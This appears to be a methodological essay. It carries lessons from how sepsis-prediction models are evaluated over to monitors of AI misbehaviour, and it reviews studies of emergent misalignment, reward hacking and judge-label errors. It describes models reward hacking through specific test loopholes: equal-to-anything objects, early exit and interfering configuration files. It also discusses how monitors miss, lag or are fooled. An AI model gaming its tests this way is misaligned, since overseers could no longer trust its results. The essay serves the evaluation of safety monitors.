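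The studies also covered different patients, with Kamran and colleagues studying inpatients and Wong and colleagues including everyone seen in the emergency department, many of whom went home within hours. It is easier to tell a septic patient from someone with a sprained ankle than from another seriously ill patient. In the Massachusetts data, the updated model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Wong and colleagues also excluded septic patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the updated model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30.1% of septic encounters in Michigan.

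The difference between 0.47 and 0.80 therefore doesn't measure how much the model improved. Neither version's results can show whether the model catches cases that clinicians missed entirely, because Sepsis-3 labels patients as septic only if they received cultures and antibiotics. A missed case counts as healthy, and an alert for it would be scored as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the alerts were live in their study and may have prompted some of the orders that define the label.

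### One patient, several onsets

The Sepsis-3 definition doesn't specify whether sepsis begins with the organ failure, the suspicion of infection, or whichever comes first, and researchers have used all three. Organ failure can precede the suspicion by up to 48 hours, so two evaluators using the same definition could date the same patient's sepsis two days apart.

In tests on MIMIC-III, a public database of American intensive-care records, the choice of interpretation changed a model's AUROC by up to 0.06, while switching between three quite different kinds of model changed it by 0.01 to 0.05. The best model under the least favourable interpretation scored below the worst model under the most favourable one, so a comparison across papers could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

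Much of this effect came from differences in which patients were included in the test. The researchers excluded patients who became septic within four hours of entering intensive care, and which patients met that criterion depended on the reading of the sepsis definition. The number of septic admissions ranged from 867 to 2,178 depending on the reading. When the researchers applied the strictest exclusions to every reading, the differences between readings shrank.

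Dutta and colleagues compared three separate definitions using the same model and the same encounters:

| Definition | Septic encounters | AUROC | Median time from arrival to onset | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 1.7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 4.1 hours | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 5.8 hours | 4.5 hours |

The lead is longest under the definition with the latest onset. In each row it is about four-fifths of the time from arrival to onset, as one would expect if the model usually alerts soon after a patient arrives and the definition determines how much later onset is recorded. This explanation isn't certain, because the definitions also pick out different patients. Still, a hospital could more than triple its advertised warning time by switching from the Adult Sepsis Event to SEP-1, without changing the model.

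### The same scores, evaluated in different ways

When a model scores a patient every hour, an evaluator has to decide which scores to compare with the label. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) compares three common methods. The researchers used a neural network trained on American intensive-care records to estimate the risk of sepsis in the next six hours. They ran it on 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin, 4,134 of which involved sepsis.

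Fixed-horizon evaluation uses one score per patient, taken six hours before the onset, and gave an AUROC of 0.61. Continuous evaluation uses every hourly score and counts those in the last six hours before an onset as positive and all the others as negative. It gave 0.67. Peak-score evaluation, which Kamran and colleagues also used, takes each patient's highest score before the onset, and its result was similar to the continuous one. (On held-out American records, continuous evaluation gave 0.84, so moving to a new country cost the model more than any of these choices.)

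Patients without sepsis have no onset, so the evaluator must also decide where their records end. If they end at discharge, the comparison includes the hours when these patients are healthiest and easiest to distinguish from septic patients, but their longer stays give them higher peak scores by chance. One solution is onset matching, which pairs each patient without sepsis with a septic patient and ends both records at the same time after admission.

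On the American records, onset matching lowered the AUROC by 0.14 for fixed-horizon evaluation and by 0.06 for continuous evaluation, but raised it by 0.04 for peak scores. On the Berlin records, it raised the AUROC for peak scores by 0.08 and made little difference to the others. The Berlin researchers consider matching essential for peak scores, but they prefer continuous evaluation without matching for judging a model in use, because clinicians don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. That is sensible for estimating how ward staff would experience the alerts, but it also gives the model credit for recognising patients who are about to go home.

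They also tested the model at very long horizons to check what it had learned. An alert 100 hours before sepsis is unlikely to reflect the sepsis itself. At such horizons, performance fell towards chance on the Berlin records but stayed above chance on the American ones, which suggests that the model had partly learned general signs of poor health or the habits of one hospital.

Measured performance also depends on whether researchers count whole visits or require alerts to fall within a time window. In the county emergency departments that Ostermayer and colleagues studied, the original Epic model alerted during 7,183 visits, and the patient had sepsis in 2,253 of them. Counted by visit, precision was 31% and sensitivity 41%. When the alert had to fall within a six-hour window for sepsis, precision was 7.6% and sensitivity 14.7%. The updated model's precision was 13% to 26% when Wong and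 colleagues counted whole encounters, but 2% to 4% when they checked whether each high score came within four hours of an onset.

Counting by patient shows whether the model ever flagged the right people. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert. The number of alerts also matters to the nurse. With the threshold set to catch 80% of cases, the Berlin model raised 0.55 false alerts per hour for each patient without sepsis. Suppressing repeat alerts for four hours reduced this to 0.14, or about one every seven hours.

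These choices help explain why published results for one product can look so inconsistent. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUROC range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the original Epic model in external tests. The lowest value matches the result that Kamran and colleagues obtained for predictions made before treatment. The first row of their table gives an AUROC of 0.87 for the same model at the same hospital.

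### What carries over to monitors of AI

Written criteria for AI misbehaviour can be met late, as sepsis criteria can. A rule that requires several exploit attempts, or a misalignment rate above 6%, may be met only after an engineer has become suspicious. Evaluators can follow Wong and colleagues and report performance twice, once up to the time the criterion was met and once up to the first recorded sign that somebody had noticed. A large difference between the two results would be a reason to doubt the early warning, although the size of the difference would depend on which sign was chosen, as it did with fluids and blood cultures.

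Human suspicion can also enter a monitor's inputs, through a user's objection, a refused permission request or extra logging switched on by a worried engineer. To check for this, an evaluator can end each transcript just before the first such sign and score what remains. The comparison runs should end at similar steps, or their extra length will raise their peak scores. The evaluator can also build a crude monitor that is given only the human reactions and the amount of logging. If it does nearly as well as the real monitor, the real one may be relying on the same clues.

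A fall of 0.15 in a hospital model's AUROC can't be used to predict how far an agent monitor's would fall, because the effect sizes changed greatly between two versions of one hospital product. Many agents also work for long periods without anyone watching. A monitor of such a run can't rely on signs of human suspicion, because nobody has become suspicious yet. But the evaluator then has no proxy for when a person would have noticed the problem, and so can't show that the alert came earlier.

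In other respects, AI monitors are easier to evaluate than sepsis models. An agent's log records exactly when it ran a forbidden command, whereas nobody can recover the moment when a patient's sepsis biologically began. The log is no help, though, in dating a gradual change in a model's dispositions. Evaluators can also rerun an agent from the step before the user objected, leave out the objection, and see whether the monitor still alerts. Hospitals can't repeat a patient's stay with the doctor's worry removed.

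## Do detectors warn of misaligned behaviour before it appears?

Three studies from 2026 tested detectors that might reveal misbehaviour in a language model before it becomes obvious. The trait-space monitor for emergent misalignment usually alerts just as the misbehaviour appears. The evidence of advance warning is better for a signal that tracks how well a model understands the flaws in its own tests, although how early it warns depends heavily on the chosen thresholds. A classifier that uses activations to detect reward hacking can't be scored for timing because its labels contain no times.

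### Early only by mistake

Nghiem and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.989 for their trait-space monitor, but it alerted before the model crossed the 6% misalignment threshold in only four of the 24 dangerous runs. In another four, it alerted after the model had crossed the threshold.

These results are compatible because the monitor estimates the model's current rate of misaligned answers. It uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and alerts when the estimate exceeds 6%, the same threshold above which a checkpoint counts as dangerous. With perfect estimates, it would alert just as the rate crossed 6% in every run, giving no lead time. It can therefore alert early only when it overestimates the rate.

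The published errors bear this out. All five of the monitor's false alarms fell in runs that crossed the line: one in each of three Llama runs and two in a single Qwen run. The four misses fell in four different runs. Suppose that each false alarm came just before a crossing and each miss just after one. The monitor was then early in four runs and late in four, and since the checkpoints were ten steps apart, its mean lead was

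$$\frac{5 \times 10 - 4 \times 10}{24} \approx 0.4 \text{ steps}$$

Both results match the published ones. The mean lead is positive only because the monitor made one more false alarm than it had misses.

The same five alerts therefore worsen the monitor's false-alarm rate and improve its lead time. An evaluator who labelled each run by its eventual outcome would count all five as early warnings and report no false alarms. An earlier version of the paper made this argument about the seven false alarms it had at the time, and described the false-alarm rate on harmless runs as effectively 0%. But only 12 test runs stayed harmless, all trained on number sequences, and zero false alarms in 12 runs is compatible with a true rate above 20%.

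The earlier version also set the threshold at 5% for both the alert and the label. It had seven false alarms and five misses, and the same calculation reproduces its mean lead of 0.8 steps. Other parts of the analysis changed too, so the threshold may not be the only cause of the difference. Raising the threshold for the label alone, to 15% for instance, would have a much larger effect. Many of the alerts would come well before the label, but the model would have been giving misaligned answers throughout that lead.

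### One answer can move the crossing

The crossing from safe to dangerous is also uncertain, because a single answer can decide it. Nghiem and colleagues measure the misalignment rate from one answer to each of 72 questions, excluding answers that are incoherent, refuse the question or consist of code. If none are excluded, four misaligned answers give a rate of 5.6%, which counts as safe, and five give 6.9%, which counts as dangerous.

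If the answers are independent, a model with a true rate of 4% would be over the threshold in about 16% of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 8% would be under it in about 31%. The recorded crossing could therefore easily be one checkpoint too early or too late. Most of the monitor's nonzero leads are only one checkpoint long, so they could be due to noise in the label.

Regrading the answers with a second judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not resolve this. Gemini put all 36 test runs on the same side of the line as GPT-4o had, but it regraded only the final checkpoint of each run, where the dangerous runs were far above the line. Llama models trained on subtle misinformation ended at about 29%, and even the more resistant Qwen models ended at 12% to 18%.

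The two judges agreed less well on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This disagreement hardly matters when 20 answers out of 72 are misaligned, but it could move the crossing when the label depends on whether a fifth answer counts as misaligned. Checking the lead would require the second judge to grade the checkpoints on either side of each crossing.

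### The cheaper alternative to prediction

An early-warning monitor should outperform direct measurement of current behaviour. In the trait-space study, the direct measurement would be to run the 72-question test at every checkpoint, which by definition would detect every crossing with a lead of zero. The monitor's mean lead is 0.4 steps, barely more than zero. A developer who wanted more warning could lower the test's alert threshold, for example to a measured rate of 3%, and the monitor would have to outperform that too at the same false-alarm rate.

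The monitor's advantage is that it costs less than the behavioural test, which has to generate answers and pay a judge to grade each one twice. The lower cost isn't evidence that misalignment appears in the activations before it appears in the answers.

Small changes to the monitor could also turn a slight lead into a lag. Its seven trait directions come from instructions that ask the model to act honestly, seek power and so on. When Nghiem and colleagues had another model paraphrase these instructions, the AUROC stayed at 0.984, but the miss rate at the 6% threshold rose from 1.8% to 8.8% (19 checkpoints). If the extra misses also came just after crossings, the monitor would lag by about 6 steps on average.

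The lead also depends on how quickly training changes the model. The main experiments train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the drift along its main axis levelled off by step 10, the first check after the start, which left almost no time for a warning. The monitor still had an AUROC of 0.93, but at the original threshold it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.

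In another test, the researchers started with a model that already gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time. The monitor measures change from the starting point, and it never raised an alert, however bad the answers became.

### A model that understands its tests

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, investigated whether a model comes to understand how its tests can be fooled before it starts reward hacking. In their main experiments, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

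The score came from an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any answer, exit before a test could fail, or add a configuration file that interferes with the testing. A second, complete set of tests, not used in training, showed whether the program worked. An attempt counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete set but less than 10% of the complete set.

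This is an unusually good outcome label because running the tests determines it, so nobody has to judge what the model intended. Onset is a criterion-based label derived from it, defined as the first evaluation at which at least 25% of attempts are hacks, provided the rate is still at least 25% at the next evaluation. Onset occurred near step 164.

At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of known hacks. For each hack, they asked whether the program solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass the tests without solving the task. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 5. The signal is the share of hacks for which all three answers score at least 4. Averaged over the training runs, it crossed 0.35 near step 124, which gives a lead of 40 steps.

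Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and say that the signal still comes first at nearby thresholds. But the length of the lead changes a great deal. The points they give on the two curves are enough to recalculate it:

| Signal threshold | Step when reached | Lead over a 25% hack rate (step 164) | Lead over a 40% hack rate (step 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Before 104 | More than 60 | More than 76 |
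| 0.35 | 124 | 40 | 56 |
| 0.55 | About 144 | About 20 | About 36 |

The same training curves could therefore support a claimed lead of 20 steps or of more than 76, depending on the alert level. The longest leads come from an alert set at 0.15, which is not useful because the signal is roughly that high in a model that solves its tasks honestly, so the alert would be on most of the time. The signal was about 0.74 at step 180, so an alert set at that level would come after the onset.

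A stricter definition of onset shortens the lead. If the line between the two known hack rates is extended backwards, it reaches 10% near step 148, only 24 steps after the signal crosses 0.35 and about four steps after it crosses 0.55. The real curve probably rises more gently at first, in which case it reaches 10% earlier and the leads are shorter still.

If the event is defined as the first hack, the alert has no lead time. Beigi and colleagues print examples from several checkpoints to show how the model's reasoning changed. In the example from step 40, the model already returns an object that equals everything, and it seems to treat this as a correct solution. By step 140 it writes in its reasoning that the trick doesn't solve the problem but will pass the tests. The alert at step 124 comes 84 steps after the first of these examples, though it may still warn that hacking will become common.

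### Forecasts from the same starting point

Both the signal and the hack rate rise during training, so the signal could come first without containing any information about what happens next. The number of completed training steps also rises before the hacking does. Beigi and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test. They took 200 checkpoints from before the onset, grouped them by their current hack rate and their current signal, and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later:

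| Current hack rate | Low signal | Medium signal | High signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Each row compares checkpoints that look about equally safe judging by current behaviour alone. In every row, a higher signal goes with much more hacking later. On average, checkpoints with almost no current hacking but a high signal later had a higher hack rate than those with a current rate of 15% to 30% and a low signal.

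This is the best evidence in the three studies that a detector can give advance warning. It doesn't depend on the 0.35 threshold or the definition of onset, and it takes the current-behaviour baseline into account. Based on the rough line above, an alert at a 10% hack rate would come about 16 steps before the 25% onset, without any questioning of the model. The hack rate alone can therefore provide some of the 40-step lead, and the table suggests that the signal adds more.

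How much the signal adds is less certain, because each group covers a wide range of current hack rates. In the top row, checkpoints with a high signal may have hack rates of 4% while those with a low signal have rates near zero, so the comparison doesn't fully hold the current rate constant.

The comparison also doesn't hold the training step constant. If hacking begins at about the same step in most runs, checkpoints with a high signal will tend to come late in training, and the step number alone might have predicted the same increase. An evaluator could test this by fitting one forecast to the hack rate and step number and another to those two plus the signal, then comparing them on held-out runs. Neighbouring checkpoints in a run are also nearly identical, so the 200 checkpoints don't amount to 200 independent observations.

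A later experiment provides some evidence against the step-number explanation. At step 180, when the model was already hacking often, the researchers made three copies of it and continued training each with a different one of the three loopholes left open. Each copy's ability to explain its open loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before it began to use that loophole heavily. The step number couldn't have predicted which loophole a copy would exploit, but the lead was less than half the original 40-step lead.

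### High signals without hacking

A warning signal also has to stay low when nothing is about to happen, and this one does less well at that. Beigi and colleagues trained another copy of the model from step 180, replacing the incomplete tests with the complete ones. The hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the signal stayed at about 0.73. An alert set at 0.35 would have stayed on for all 80 steps of this training. The signal also stayed at about 0.73 when they closed all three loopholes.

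Beigi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model kept the ability to hack and stopped using it. When they brought back the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Their interpretation is reasonable, and a developer would want to know about such an ability. But if the label is "hacking becomes common within the next 40 steps", most of those alerts were false alarms. They count as correct only if the label is "would hack if the tests were flawed again", which requires an experiment to establish.

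Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. Among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models also tested, an instruction-tuned Llama model ended with a signal of 0.82 and a hack rate of 48%. The larger Qwen model had a lower signal, 0.78, but a higher hack rate, 65%. A small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with a signal of only 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, so low signals do occur where there is little hacking. The evidence does not include a false-alarm rate from a set of ordinary training runs, some of which never develop hacking. Without one, nobody can compare the 40-step lead with the lead that random alarms would give.

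### Information from the end of the run

Beigi and colleagues also looked for the same understanding in the model's activations. For each of the three questions, they took the model's activations on examples where it had answered well, subtracted its average activations on examples where it had answered badly, and used the difference as a direction. They could then measure how far the activations pointed in that direction at any checkpoint. This signal appeared slightly before the questioning did:

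| Ability | Step, from activations | Step, from questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program solves the task | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests will accept | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the tests | 96 | 103 |

In these figures, activations give the earliest signal, 68 steps before the onset even for the last ability to appear, but this signal could only be calculated afterwards. The researchers built the directions from the model's activations and answers at step 200, after the hacking had become common, and then applied them to the earlier checkpoints. The data needed to calculate the signal didn't exist at step 22.

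Using later information to build a detector is called look-ahead. The withdrawn study of machine bearings had a similar problem, since its baseline depended on knowing when each bearing would fail. The directions are still meaningful despite the look-ahead. Directions built from shuffled labels performed near chance, and removing the real ones from the activations cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points while barely affecting the model's coding ability when there were no tests to exploit. Data from step 200 is legitimate for explaining afterwards how the hacking works, but to support an early-warning claim, the researchers would have to build the directions from one run, fix them and the alert threshold, and apply them to a new run as it trains.

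The questioning is easier to use live, but it may depend on later knowledge in a less obvious way. It needs examples of hacks to ask about, which the researchers could collect because they knew about the loopholes. A developer who knew about a loophole would normally close it, so to show that the signal warns of unknown exploits, the questions would have to use hacks from other environments. The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.35 after seeing both complete curves.

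The trait-space monitor is stronger in this respect. Nghiem and colleagues extracted its directions from each model before fine-tuning and chose its threshold on separate training runs, so it could have run live exactly as tested. Its disappointing lead is therefore a fairer estimate of the warning a developer would get than the 68-step lead is.

### A coming hack, or only the adapter?

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to detect reward hacking while a model is writing a single response. They trained two adapters for each of three models, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. One was trained on ordinary instructions and answers, and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of everyday tasks whose example answers exploit the scoring method, for instance by stuffing in keywords.

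The monitor reads activations in the model's last four layers. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses them as a small number of active features, and a linear classifier then gives each token a probability of hacking. The monitor averages these probabilities over the response, or over the reasoning if the model reasons before answering. It reports a hack if the average is at least 0.5.

The classifier was trained on provenance labels, which marked every token from the reward-hacking adapter as a hack and every token from the ordinary adapter as honest, even words like "the" and sentences with nothing to exploit. So it learned to tell which adapter was running. Its results will overlap with hacking to the extent that the reward-hacking adapter hacks, but fine-tuning also changes a model's style, the typical length of its responses and much else, and a classifier can use any of these differences.

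Wilhelm and colleagues report that the signal often emerges early in the reasoning, and they present this as a way to catch misbehaviour sooner than by judging the finished output. Scores started high and then fell in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. In Falcon, the pattern depended on the adapter.

A high early score could mean that the model is preparing to hack. It could equally mean that the classifier has detected the adapter, whose weights are active from the first token. If so, the apparent warning time has no natural limit, because a perfect adapter detector could raise an alert before the user types a question.

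No token is labelled as the onset of reward hacking, so an evaluator can't use the scores to tell these explanations apart or to calculate how early the monitor warned. The evaluator could label the onset by marking the first sentence in each response that serves the scoring rule at the expense of the task. They could also give the reward-hacking adapter questions with no scoring rule to exploit. If the monitor's scores stayed just as high, it would be detecting the adapter rather than reward hacking.

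### What mixed adapters add

Wilhelm and colleagues did carry out one test that goes beyond the two original adapters. They trained others on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking data, none of which the classifier had seen. GPT-4o judged whether each finished answer was a hack, and the researchers compared the monitor's verdicts with these labels. The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity and have a maximum of 1:

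| Share of reward-hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The test improves on the training labels because it is based on the behaviour in each answer. The test also makes it unlikely that the classifier merely memorised two particular adapters. The average hacking probability rose with the share of reward-hacking data, though less clearly in Qwen. This rise could come from the habit of hacking or from incidental traces of the training, since more reward-hacking data would strengthen both.

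The useful comparison is between hacks and honest answers from the same mixed adapter, because the adapter's identity can't explain any difference in their scores. F1 is a weak test of whether a monitor can distinguish the two. If 80% of an adapter's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89.

The perfect scores for the ordinary adapters suggest that the calculation also counts answers correctly labelled honest. If so, a monitor that never alerted could score well on adapters that rarely hack. Falcon and Qwen also each score the same at 10% as at 90%, which is surprising if the amount of hacking differed as much as the training data did. A separate AUROC for each mixed adapter would be much more informative.

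One result hints that the scores reflect more than the adapter's identity. For Llama and Falcon adapters trained with 5% or 10% reward-hacking data, asking the model to reason before answering raised the average score, while the ordinary adapters' scores stayed low. The adapter was the same with and without reasoning, so its identity alone can't explain the increase. However, the scored text also changed, because the monitor averaged over the reasoning when the model was asked to reason and over the answer when it wasn't.

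The monitor can classify responses from unseen adapters with some success. When the model reasons first, the monitor can do this before the final answer, which would be useful for blocking. Whether it can do so before the model starts planning the hack in its reasoning is untested.

### Same questions, different training

As a control in the trait-space study, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either reckless or cautious answers to the same 1,000 prompts about extreme sports. Both groups had the same topic and amount of training, so a monitor that reacted only to those would flag both. At the final checkpoint, the monitor flagged 10 of the 12 runs trained on reckless answers and none of the 12 trained on cautious ones.

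They also labelled every checkpoint by how the model behaved. The reckless runs produced 156 checkpoints, including the starting points, and only 96 were above the 6% line. With provenance labels, an alert at any of the other 60 would have counted as a correct detection, even though the model had not yet crossed the line or, in one Qwen run, finished below it.

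## How do wrong labels distort a monitor's measured accuracy?

Labels based on behaviour can be wrong too, and the effect on a monitor's score depends on whether the monitor makes the same mistakes. In simulations from *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023), measured accuracy was usually too low when the classifier and the labels erred independently, and too high when they strongly tended to err on the same cases.

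### Scoring a monitor against a fallible judge

Suppose an AI judge labels a set of transcripts, which are records of what an agent wrote and did. A share $\pi$ of them are truly bad. Write $Se_M$ and $Sp_M$ for the monitor's true sensitivity and specificity, and $Se_J$ and $Sp_J$ for the judge's. Independent errors means that, among the truly bad transcripts, the monitor is no more likely to miss the ones the judge misses, and among the good ones, it is no more likely to flag the ones the judge flags. The monitor's apparent sensitivity, measured against the judge's labels, is then

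$$Se' = \frac{\pi\, Se_M Se_J + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_M)(1-Sp_J)}{\pi\, Se_J + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_J)}$$

The numerator is the share of transcripts that both flag, including good ones that both flag by mistake. The denominator is the share that the judge flags, rightly or wrongly. Apparent specificity is the same calculation for the transcripts that the judge labels good:

$$Sp' = \frac{(1-\pi)\, Sp_M Sp_J + \pi(1-Se_M)(1-Se_J)}{(1-\pi)\, Sp_J + \pi(1-Se_J)}$$

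If the errors overlap, both formulas need an extra term. Let $c_1$ be the share of bad transcripts that both flag minus $Se_M Se_J$, the share expected if the errors were independent. Let $c_0$ be the same difference for good transcripts, where the expected share is $(1-Sp_M)(1-Sp_J)$. Adding $\pi c_1 + (1-\pi)c_0$ to both numerators corrects the formulas. The denominators don't change.

Now take 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are truly bad. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, so it catches 90 of the bad transcripts and raises 99 false alarms. The judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, so it finds 80 bad transcripts and wrongly flags 99 good ones. The counts below compare independent errors with a case in which the monitor's 99 false alarms fall on exactly the judge's 99 false positives:

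| Monitor | Judge's label | Truly bad | Truly good, independent errors | Truly good, shared false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Bad | 72 | 1 | 99 |
| Alert | Good | 18 | 98 | 0 |
| No alert | Bad | 8 | 98 | 0 |
| No alert | Good | 2 | 9,703 | 9,801 |

The judge labels 179 transcripts bad in both cases. If the judge's errors are independent of the monitor's, the monitor alerts on 73 of those transcripts, for an apparent sensitivity of 41%. If the two share false positives, the monitor alerts on 171, or 96%.

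| | True value | Measured, independent errors | Measured, shared false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 41% | 96% |
| Specificity | 99% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 48% | 39% | 90% |

The monitor catches the same number of bad transcripts and raises the same number of false alarms throughout. The misleading precision could cause the most harm, because a developer who expected nine in ten alerts to be real would find that fewer than half were.

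### Why rare misbehaviour makes it worse

When bad transcripts are rare, a judge with a low error rate can still produce mostly wrong positive labels. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, a judge that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will label 179 transcripts as bad. Only 80 of those labels are correct, a precision of 45%. A perfect monitor would alert on only those 80 of the 179, so its measured sensitivity would also be 45%.

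With a perfect reference standard, sensitivity doesn't depend on the base rate. Foody points out that this stops being true once the reference errs. Here is the same monitor, scored against the same judge with independent errors, at four base rates:

| Base rate | Judge's precision | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.8% | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 81.0% | 97.0% |
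| 1% | 44.7% | 40.8% | 98.8% |
| 0.1% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 99.0% |

So a developer could measure a sensitivity of 89% on a balanced benchmark and 41% on ordinary traffic, and conclude that the monitor had failed to generalise, even though its real sensitivity was 90% both times. On the balanced benchmark, the wrong labels mainly lower the measured specificity, because when the judge misses a bad transcript, a correct alert on it is counted as a false alarm.

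When misbehaviour is rare, improving the judge's specificity helps far more than improving its sensitivity. If the judge in the example found every bad transcript but kept its 1% false-positive rate, the monitor's apparent sensitivity would rise only from 41% to 46%. If the judge instead cut its false-positive rate to 0.1% and still missed a fifth of the bad transcripts, the apparent sensitivity would be 80%.

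The example monitor is better than its judge, since it finds ten more bad transcripts with the same number of false positives. But an exact copy of the judge would score 100% on every measure computed from the judge's labels. A developer who picks monitors by their agreement with the judge, or trains a monitor on the judge's labels, will tend to get a near copy of the judge, including its mistakes.

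A worthless detector can look accurate if it makes the same mistakes as the reference labels. Foody simulated a classifier that was right only half the time on each class, no better than a coin toss, and scored it against a reference that was wrong on 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also got wrong. With equal numbers of good and bad cases, the two disagree on only 20% of cases, so the classifier appears to be 80% accurate.

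### How likely are shared errors?

The monitor and the judge may lack the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses models that look for infection at the root of a tooth on X-rays that dentists have labelled. Neither the models nor the dentists can find an infection that the X-ray doesn't show. A three-dimensional scan, read by someone who hasn't seen the X-ray, is an independent but imperfect reference, since it finds about 90% of the infections that tissue samples confirm. Similarly, if a monitor and a judge both read an agent's chain of thought, they will miss any plan the agent never writes down. The complete set of tests that Beigi and colleagues used to identify hacks is a more independent reference for such a monitor, because it checks the program itself.

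Some cases may also be hard for both the monitor and the method used to label them. Blood culture, the usual reference for typhoid, finds only about half of infections. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) pooled 16 comparisons of genetic tests with blood culture and obtained a sensitivity of 96%. If both methods struggle when there are few bacteria in the blood, this figure is a poor guide to how well genetic tests detect the infections that culture misses. Labels from an AI judge that recognises only blatant misbehaviour would likewise inflate the measured sensitivity of a monitor with the same weakness.

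When the monitor and the judge are both language models, they may have learned the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged the others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it would have given the same answers.

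*Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* examined judges that choose the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for models within Google's Gemini family. The correlation between these models and open-weight judges, whose weights anyone can download, was only 0.07. An evaluator could reduce shared errors by choosing a judge from the other group, though the experiment doesn't establish why the gap exists. But using a judge that is built differently may not be enough, because in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)*, language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge.

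Nor does a panel of judges fix shared errors by majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* estimates how many independent judges would be worth as much as a panel of $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\phi$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

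These studies compared judges with other judges on questions and answers, so they don't show how much an agent monitor's errors overlap with its judge's. But even a moderate overlap affects the monitor's apparent sensitivity. If the monitor's and judge's false positives in the 10,000-transcript example had a correlation of 0.4, the apparent sensitivity would be 63%. At a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 90%, which matches the true sensitivity only by coincidence, and nobody could tell that from the score alone.

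### Correcting the rate of bad behaviour

When an evaluator knows how often the judge errs, the simplest repair is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the judge flags a share $p$ of transcripts, the corrected base rate is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p + Sp_J - 1}{Se_J + Sp_J - 1}$$

In the example, the judge flags 1.79% of transcripts, and the formula gives $(0.0179 + 0.99 - 1)/0.79 = 1\%$, the true base rate. The correction doesn't depend on the monitor, so errors that the monitor and judge share can't affect it.

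The formula requires a very accurate estimate of the judge's specificity when misbehaviour is rare. If the true specificity were 99% but the evaluator believed it was 98.5%, the formula would give 37 bad transcripts rather than 100. At 99.5%, it would give 162, and at 98% the answer would be negative. Estimating the base rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 15,000 hand-labelled good transcripts, which is more than the whole test contains.

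*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)* applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments that an AI classifier had sorted into similar and dissimilar. The specificity estimate came from 94 hand-labelled pairs, of which the classifier got three wrong, so any measured rate below 3.2% became zero after correction. One more error would have raised that threshold to 4.3%. The researchers resampled the error rates to include this uncertainty in their confidence intervals, and anyone using the correction should do the same.

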